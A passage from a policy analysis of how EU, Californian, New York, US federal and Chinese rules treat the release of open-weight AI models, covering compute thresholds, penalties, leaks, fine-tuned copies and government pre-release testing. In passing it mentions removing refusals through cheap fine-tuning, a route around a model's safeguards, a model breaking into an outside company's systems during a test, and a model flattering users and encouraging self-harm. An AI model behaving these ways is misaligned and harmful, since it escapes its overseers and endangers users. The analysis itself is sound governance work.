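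The Code requires signatories to include a safety margin in that comparison, while AI 800-1 only suggests one. The Code's margin must allow for three sources of error: capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people circumvent or deactivate. All three matter greatly for open weights, because users can keep improving a published model and can remove its safeguards.

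Measure 4.2 of the Code is the closest that laws now in force come to a duty not to release a model. A signatory may proceed with developing, supplying or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The provider sets the criteria and applies them itself. By the time it places the model on the market, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the provider has to justify its decision to proceed and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A provider acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends its main reasons for proceeding straight away. The delay matters little for a hosted model, because the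 AI Office can still press for changes after reading the report. If the provider has published the weights, however, people may have been copying them for three weeks by then.

"Recall" is also an odd remedy for published weights. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, as getting a system returned, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider can remove its own download page, but it cannot do any of those things to a copy on somebody else's computer.

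### What the Code asks of open-weight developers

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking (using prompts that defeat a model's refusals), given how the provider plans to distribute the model. Refusal training that is adequate for a model behind an API may therefore be inadequate if anyone can fine-tune the weights. The Code's examples of safeguards include withholding the weights from public download at first, a form of staged release.

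Signatories of the Code must keep monitoring a model after release, even an open-weight one. Some of the methods the Code lists would still work for open-weight models, such as checking public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model. Özcan and colleagues observe that because such monitoring is difficult, the Code emphasizes pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

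De Gregorio, writing about the Code's third draft, objected that measures such as usage limits and monitoring suited only closed models. The final wording on distribution strategy partly addresses this objection, because a provider can't rely on a filter that won't be there once the weights are released. But the Code leaves providers to find safeguards that still work after fine-tuning. If none exists for a dangerous capability, Measure 4.2 implies that the provider should not publish the weights.

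Protecting a model from theft is the only commitment that open release removes. Signatories must secure a model's weights until the weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted. They are exempt if an open-weight model is already more capable.

### The EU's open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from three of the EU AI Act's ordinary duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

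To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider may not charge for it. PPC Land reports that a provider breaks this condition by charging for commercial use under a second licence, or by collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data is collected strictly for security.

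The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers owe every duty in the Act whether or not they publish the weights. It therefore frees publishers of smaller models from paperwork but does not affect the duty to assess and reduce severe risks.

De Gregorio thought the term "free and open-source" dangerously ambiguous. A strict reading that required the training data would disqualify most open-weight models and subject them to all the systemic-risk duties, while a loose reading might let risky models escape scrutiny. The Commission's FAQ largely removes the problem because it requires the weights, architecture and usage information, but not the training data. Failing to qualify adds only the ordinary documentation duties, since systemic risk depends on a model's capabilities, not its licence.

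### When somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider

Anyone can fine-tune a published model, and the EU had to decide when such a person takes on a provider's duties. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains. The Commission generally presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If *C* is the original model's training compute and *m* the compute used to modify it, the presumption applies when

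*m* > *C* / 3

Someone modifying a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would have to use more than 10^25 to become a provider, which is also the threshold for systemic risk. Few fine-tuners use nearly that much. Those who exceed it become providers only of their own modification, so they document only their changes and new training data.

The compute rule is poorly suited to misuse risk, because removing a model's refusals could greatly change its systemic risk while using very little computing power. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the guidelines' one-third figure as an "indicative criterion", and the Commission judges significant changes case by case, so it could in principle treat a dangerous modification that used little compute as a new model. However, the FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and gives the one-third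 rule as the test.

### Enforcement in the EU

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Article 101 of the Act caps those fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

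The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties apply to AI systems with sensitive uses and are separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

### SB 1047, California's vetoed bill

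California nearly enacted a much stricter law in 2024. The Legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The bill's final text covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Before making such a model available for public or commercial use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. The developer then had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. It also had to publish its safety protocol, with redactions, so the bill combined all four kinds of duty.

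Before it began training, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This mattered especially to publishers of open weights, because nobody can shut down someone else's copy of a published model. The final text limited the requirement to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so an open-weight developer could comply by being able to stop its own training runs and servers.

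Under the bill, the original developer's duty of reasonable care extended to derivative models, which included unmodified copies and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a copy with at least that much computing power, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the developer's duties for it.

De Gregorio argues that a "reasonable care" standard burdens open-weight developers disproportionately, because they can neither see nor control what others do with their models. The standard was possible to meet, since it required only what a careful developer would do. But a careful developer knows that others can fine-tune away its safeguards, so for a model with dangerous abilities, reasonable care might well have meant not publishing the weights. Supporters and opponents of the bill could both accept this and still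 disagree about whether it was desirable.

### SB 53: disclosure and a promise the developer writes itself

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 grew out of their report. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) covers "frontier models", foundation models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

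A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Because this definition includes copying and modification, it covers published weights. Open weights are neither exempt nor subject to extra duties. Giving someone the model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report need only contain basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

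The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack in which a criminal personally directs the model seems to fall outside all three, although this is one of the most common worries about misuse. The EU's Code covers this case because its category of cyber offence includes making attacks easier for people.

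SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. If a company promises in its framework not to deploy a model above some level of capability, it breaks the law by deploying one. The company chooses how strict that promise is. According to an Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans.

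The company can also rewrite its framework. It must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a "material modification", a term the law does not define, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A developer could apparently relax a rule, release a model that the old rule would have prohibited, and publish its justification afterwards. The main restraints would be possible damage to its reputation and a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

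Only California's attorney general can sue for a breach of the law. Only large frontier developers face its civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue. The EU's percentage cap on fines is 3%, or 15 times as much, and its alternative cap of €15 million is higher still.

### The RAISE Act after its amendment

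New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's law but is now close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed an agreed amendment that cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

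The New York State Senate's amended text, *S. 8828*, defines "frontier model", "deploy" and "catastrophic risk" as California's SB 53 does, and imposes the same duty to publish a transparency report and follow a framework. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California.

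New York also has a registration rule, which bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people. The ban applies regardless of how dangerous the model is. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

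The regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements. It opened its register on 10 November 2026. A week later, the attorney general announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul has said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). A kill switch could stop a hosted model, but for open weights it would face the same difficulty as SB 1047's shutdown rule, and New York would have to decide whether to exempt copies outside the developer's control.

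### Federal attempts to override the state laws

SB 53 does not apply where Congress overrides it. Shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. In June 2026, a draft federal bill proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). New York was still preparing to enforce its law in November 2026. Federal testing of models before release is voluntary and does not replace the state duties.

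| | EU AI Act with the Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or designated | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Trigger | Placing on the market; the Code also covers development and use | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | As in SB 53, plus registration before developing, deploying or operating | Starting training; use; public or commercial availability |
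| Duty to assess | Yes | Through the developer's own framework | Through the developer's own framework | Yes |
| Duty to disclose | Report to the AI Office | Public report | Public report and registration | Public protocol, with redactions |
| Duty to reduce risk | Yes | As the framework promises | As the framework promises | Reasonable care |
| Duty not to release | Under the Code, if risk is unacceptable | Only if the framework contains one | Only if the framework contains one, or if unregistered | If risk is unreasonable |
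| First judge of adequacy | The provider; the AI Office reviews | The developer | The developer | The developer, with outside audits |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Linked to the cost of training |
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Never |

### A model used only inside the company

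The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission also treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that screens a bank's customers would count even if nobody outside the company used it directly. Signatories of the Code of Practice also have duties during development, before any such use begins.

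Because the laboratory has not deployed the model, SB 53 does not require a transparency report. If the laboratory is a large developer, though, its framework must cover risks from internal use, and it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments, normally every three months. New York has a similar rule and also requires registration, even if the laboratory only develops a frontier model in the state without deploying it. SB 1047 would have required an assessment before the laboratory used the model for anything beyond training and evaluation.

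### A hosted model whose weights come out months later

When a company publishes the weights of a model it has offered through an API for months, the risk can change greatly. In the phishing example, the risk would have risen more than sixfold.

The EU defines placing a model on the market as making it available for the first time. The company did that in January, so publishing the weights later doesn't count as placing it on the market again. The company hasn't created a new model either, because the Commission's guidelines, which METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes, treat all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle. The guidelines also call for continuous assessment, with more thorough measures "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model", which surely include the decision to publish the weights.

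A signatory of the Code must also update its report when the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. If those reasons included filters and account bans, they stop holding in June. The Code requires the update beforehand only where the provider deliberately changes the model, and a company might say that it has changed only the distribution, not the model. Measure 4.2 mostly closes that gap because it forbids "making available" a model with unacceptable risk, and that term covers every supply, not just the first.

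The gap is wider in California and New York. Their laws require a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, and the weights published in June are neither. On a plain reading, the company owes no new report, although it has just given up most of its control over the model. It would be bound only if its own framework treated publication as a separate decision. It would be simple to amend the laws to require a report when weights are published.

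### Leaked weights

If an employee copies the weights of an unreleased model and posts them online, the company has neither placed the model on the market nor deployed it, because it has not supplied the model to anyone. The duties tied to release therefore never begin, even though the practical result is the same as an open-weight release.

The remaining duties are to prevent leaks and to report them. Signatories of the Code must protect their weights against insiders as well as outside thieves, and have five days to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights. Large developers in California and New York must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". But those states count a leak as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or catastrophic harm. Until then, a company would not have to tell either state that its weights were circulating on a public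 forum.

The Code is also unclear about stolen weights. It requires a company to protect the weights until they are publicly available for download, but does not specify who must have made them available. If a thief published them, the company could argue that its duty had ended. There would be little point in guarding a file that everybody has, but it would be strange for a security failure to end the company's duty to keep the weights secure.

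### A download open only to vetted users

A gated download counts as release under all the laws now in force, unless the model is shared mainly for evaluation. The EU's definition sets no minimum number of recipients, and in California and New York one third party is enough. A company that sends its weights to a single hospital for use in diagnosis has deployed the model, but one that sends them to a university mainly for evaluation has not. Meta's first LLaMA release, to researchers who applied, would have been a borderline case, because some researchers want to study a model and others want to build something with it.

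The American exception depends on the recipient's purpose, regardless of how well the recipient protects the weights. If an evaluator's copy leaked, as LLaMA's weights did, the model would be public before the developer was required to issue a transparency report.

In the EU, a gated model doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption because its weights are not public. For the same reason, a signatory must still protect the weights. That seems right, though the company now depends on every recipient to keep them secure.

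### A stranger's fine-tuned copy

Take an open-weight model that needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a stranger who fine-tunes it and posts the result. The computing power at which the stranger would take on a developer's duties differs between the laws:

| Law | The stranger must use | Share of the original's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 4 × 10^25 operations | One third |
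| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Five sixths |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | One quarter |

The figure for SB 53 and the RAISE Act follows from how they define a frontier model and a frontier developer. A model's compute total includes the compute spent on the model it builds on, so the stranger's copy is a frontier model. But the stranger might not be a frontier developer, because that term covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the stranger used only part of the total.

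If someone who downloads the model only wants to remove its refusals, 10^20 operations might be more than enough. That is less than a millionth of the compute used in the original training, and below every legal compute threshold. Under the laws now in force, nobody would normally have to assess the modified copy before it goes online. The EU comes closest to covering this case, because a provider that follows the Code should have considered fine-tuning attacks before publishing the original model. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring the original developer to take reasonable care over such copies.

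New York's RAISE Act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a catastrophic harm. If the harm comes from a copy of a model that a stranger has altered, the original developer can readily blame that person, who may be impossible to find.

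## Government testing before release and the exemption of open-weight models

Under the European and American laws that bind developers, the company that made a model is the first to judge its risk. In 2026 the US government set up a voluntary framework to test the most capable models itself before release. According to press reports, the framework exempts open-weight models.

### How a government review differs from a developer's assessment

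A developer that assesses its own model has a stake in the result and often lacks the secret information that governments hold about weapons and cyberattacks. Government testers can use that information and run the same test on models from rival companies. But they have less time with each model and know less about how it works. Their government may also have its own interests, such as using the model or favouring one company over another.

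How much a government review can achieve depends on who does the testing, how long they have, which dangers they test for and whether the state can block the release. The power to block makes the review a licensing system, but even without it, a review can lead a developer to fix a flaw or give the owners of vulnerable systems time to prepare.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns defending government computer systems. Section 3, on new AI models, gave officials 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for cooperating with developers.

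The tests are classified benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other agencies, decides which models reach it and so count as "covered frontier models". The order contains no similar process for biological or chemical weapons. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but had mediocre cyber capabilities would fall below the threshold.

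Under the framework's voluntary process, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not the public. If a developer wants its partners to start on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 1 September, and the public might wait until November. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

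The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model. But that clause limits only what officials may do under section 3. They keep their powers under other laws, and they used one of those powers ten days later.

### The shutdown of two Anthropic models

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

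The legal basis was export control law, which can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even if nothing leaves the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind. According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised the concern.

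On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions in a letter telling Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for either model. Access returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Officials approved those partners case by case, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

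After June, leading companies could hardly regard government review as optional. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the arrangement was a "soft compliance system", since a company cannot realistically refuse if the White House considers its model dangerous. The government also relied heavily on the models being hosted. Anthropic could comply at once because they ran on servers it controlled, but it could not have done so if the weights had been published.

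### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around the end of July and presented it at the White House on 4 August to about a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so even the companies rely largely on memory. The fullest account of the contents is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which draws on several people briefed on the meetings.

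| | Executive order | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Who reviews | The NSA director designates covered models; several agencies design the process | Officials from various parts of the administration |
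| Length | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days before release |
| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Power to block a release | None created | None reported |

The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described the exemption as covering open models made by US companies. Chinese open models are outside the framework in any case, because it depends on developers volunteering. According to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told the companies that they might later extend the framework to open-weight models.

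Nobody outside the government seems sure what the framework covers. It reportedly does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and one source told Axios that the government in effect expects companies to know when they are making a frontier model. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but thought it might not cover Meta and SpaceX.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the document (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for it on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group objects that the executive branch is choosing, without any legal authority, which companies can release products and which customers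 can use them.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. One record is a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI laboratories which trusted partners the government had cleared. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the rules. The only record the government identified on its legal authority is a draft executive order from May.

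The framework's title, length and date are therefore official, but its contents, including the exemption for open weights, are known only from what unnamed participants told reporters and what officials said in private meetings.

### Competition with Chinese open models

One argument for the exemption is that Chinese laboratories will not submit their models to the US government for review. A review would therefore delay only American open models, and users who didn't want to wait could download Qwen or Kimi instead. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

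But American closed models also compete with Chinese open ones, and under the exemption only the American closed models face review. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, would remove the imbalance by requiring every model sold in the United States, whether open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with US safety rules. He argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that this would also strengthen the American position in talks with China. It would not help American developers competing in other countries, where Chinese models would still be available without review.

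The administration has considered separate measures against Chinese models. One would let US companies host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would bar American access without a licence.

### The burden on small developers

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an article in AI Frontiers, argues that precautionary rules burden open developers most. It cites repeated proposals in Congress to allow open release only of low-risk frontier models. These proposals would make it a crime to upload or even download other models. A month of secure storage and access logs would be a minor expense for Google but could be a serious one for a start-up.

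A capability threshold already deals with most of this concern. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework anyway. The exemption also spares large American publishers of open weights, such as Google, Meta and Nvidia, the cost of a review they can afford.

Small developers have a better complaint about the secrecy. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it. Open-source developers were largely absent when officials previewed the framework, and Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies benefit because they have read the rules. A start-up that has never seen the framework cannot prepare for its possible extension to open-weight models.

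### The value of open models to defenders

高 reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue open models strengthen defensive cybersecurity as well as competition. On this view, delaying an open release also delays the people who would use the model to repair their systems.

A review of up to 30 days would delay those defenders, but it could also help them. The executive order gives trusted partners early access to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same model. That head start would matter more before an open-weight release, because nobody could later suspend the attackers' access.

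Supporters of open-weight release can answer that the government chooses the trusted partners. A small clinic is unlikely to be among them and might get its first useful tool only when the weights are published. That is a good reason to publish the weights eventually, but a weaker reason to skip a month of testing first.

### The lag behind closed models

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so the government may already have tested a more capable closed model by the time an open one is released. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and argues that this leaves time to prepare. The post is about AI systems seizing control, but its reasoning also applies to misuse.

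Raschka's more recent estimate of about three months would leave half as much time. The argument also doesn't justify an exemption very well. If "state-of-the-art" means the best models of the moment, lagging open models would not be covered anyway, and the exemption would matter only once they had caught up. If the threshold is a fixed level of cyber capability, as the order suggests, open models will cross it some months after closed ones. By then there would be a general warning from earlier tests, but no government would have examined the particular model about to be released.

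### Whether testing an open model would achieve anything

Users can strip the safeguards from published weights, sometimes within minutes, so a government that tested the safeguarded version would learn little about the version criminals use. MacCarthy takes this objection seriously, citing Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic and got an answer.

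MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning them or by distillation (training a new model on an existing model's outputs). This comparison is weak because fine-tuning a closed model normally happens on the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse or stop it, and distillation copies some of a model's abilities into a different model without unlocking the original. A better reply is that the tests in the executive order measure what a model can do. A cyber benchmark can reveal a dangerous ability whether or not the model's refusals can later be removed, as long as the testers remove or get around them first.

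A related objection is that the government could not act on a bad test result. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that most people download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. He says a ban would push the model to the margins of the internet, as bans do with other illegal goods. For companies and developers outside US jurisdiction, he looks to cooperation with China.

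Banning an open-weight model after its weights are published would probably reduce casual misuse a good deal, but it would do much less to stop a capable group, which needs only one copy of the weights and its own hardware. A ban before publication would be far more effective, but the present framework gives no one the power to impose one.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policy should target conduct rather than open weights. In its account, the US government recently used trade and sanctions tools against Chinese developers over conduct involving fraudulent API access and smuggled chips. Punishing that conduct may well be right, but it would not show what a criminal could do with a model.

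### Equal risk and irreversible release

MacCarthy mainly argues that open and closed models present the same kinds of risk, and that publishing the weights is a business decision that should not change a developer's duties. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into an outside company's systems during a security test. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing 1.1 rigorously and exempting 1.2 because anyone will be able to download it. Most of his examples involve models acting outside their instructions, but the same reasoning applies to misuse.

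The difference between open and closed models is also an argument for reviewing open ones. If a government misses a danger in a hosted model, it can still have the developer restrict access later, as it did with Anthropic in June. It cannot do this once the weights are published, so the exemption removes review where a mistake is hardest to correct. The exemption also lets a developer avoid review by choosing an irreversible form of release, though few companies would give up the income from a leading closed model just for that.

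Supporters of the exemption could reply that an irreversible decision justifies a review only if the review is effective. The current one is secret, voluntary and short, and its benchmarks concentrate on hacking. It might miss the danger and still establish that the state has a say over what people publish. This criticism of the framework is fair, but it applies to closed models too. The objections about cost, competition and secrecy support a high threshold, a firm deadline and published rules. They do not give a strong reason to exempt an open-weight model when an equally capable closed model, which is easier to withdraw, must be reviewed.

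### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 brief by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes combining open release with review. Its starting point is that developers increasingly build on Qwen or DeepSeek. One reason is that American open releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around. The leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

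Those laboratories also want Congress to grant them an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate with competitors on security threats and the theft of their models. The brief proposes that a laboratory claiming this protection commit in return to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, "once those models pass independent risk evaluations".

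The proposal would make each release depend on a prior evaluation. This would be stricter than the August framework, although the proposal is sometimes grouped with arguments for leaving open models alone. A company that never wanted to release its model might be happy for it to fail, so the evaluator would have to check whether the company had made a real effort to pass as well as whether the model was safe.

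### How China treats open-weight release

American decisions about open weights have limited effect while Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. The Chinese government could stop these releases, but it allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers from this that officials did not consider those releases an unacceptable risk.

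In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", which many observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, points out that the phrase goes back to a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, and that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. The Chinese government routinely demands both development and security, and Webster thinks it has not yet decided how to balance them for open models.

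China benefits considerably from open models. They bring Chinese technology into workflows around the world, attract investors and talent to start-ups, and undercut American companies' prices. They also suit a country short of advanced chips, because other people supply the hardware to run them.

Webster considers what might change the Chinese government's mind, drawing on conversations with Chinese and international experts. Dissidents using AI to threaten Communist Party rule are unlikely to change it, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need. Cyberattacks on Chinese systems are a more plausible trigger. A joint US and British government analysis rated recent Chinese models well behind the top American ones at offensive hacking, but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work. Even so, an attacker needs skill and computing power as well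 as a model, and China was already vulnerable to the strongest foreign states.

A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also alarm Chinese leaders. They could require developers to filter training data or make models refuse dangerous requests, without banning open release. And because Chinese models trail American ones, officials may expect any disaster to happen in the United States first, giving them time to block the next Chinese release. Like the American argument from lag, that expectation becomes less reliable as the gap between the two countries' models shrinks.

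Companies may close their models without a government order. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks this was probably because the company has a large cloud business to support. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to releasing its top models openly, while seeking a share of the revenue from outside companies that host them.

Webster wrote in August, before the Chinese government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September and proposed new export controls on 16 October. The draft controls cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. If that licensing applied to a model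 covered by the controls whose weights were not yet public, Chinese officials would have the power to approve open releases in advance, a power the American order expressly does not create.

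## What a developer can no longer control once weights are public

Anyone who wants to prevent misuse of an open-weight model has the best chance of doing so before the first download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the reasons: people can modify these models however they like, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. These facts support an argument for treating publication as a separate decision, with four premises and a conclusion:

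1. Assessment before release is always uncertain.
2. The developer of a hosted model can correct errors later.
3. Nobody can recall published weights or make sure that people update them.
4. Safeguards around a model do not travel with its weights, and users can remove the safeguards inside them.
5. The developer therefore has to settle everything before publishing.

This argument implies that a developer can still publish a model's weights but needs stronger grounds than for hosting the model, because the same mistake has worse consequences once the weights are public.

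### Which controls survive

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

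The table below combines their account with the framework by Tse and colleagues and *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a survey of methods by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

| Control | Hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
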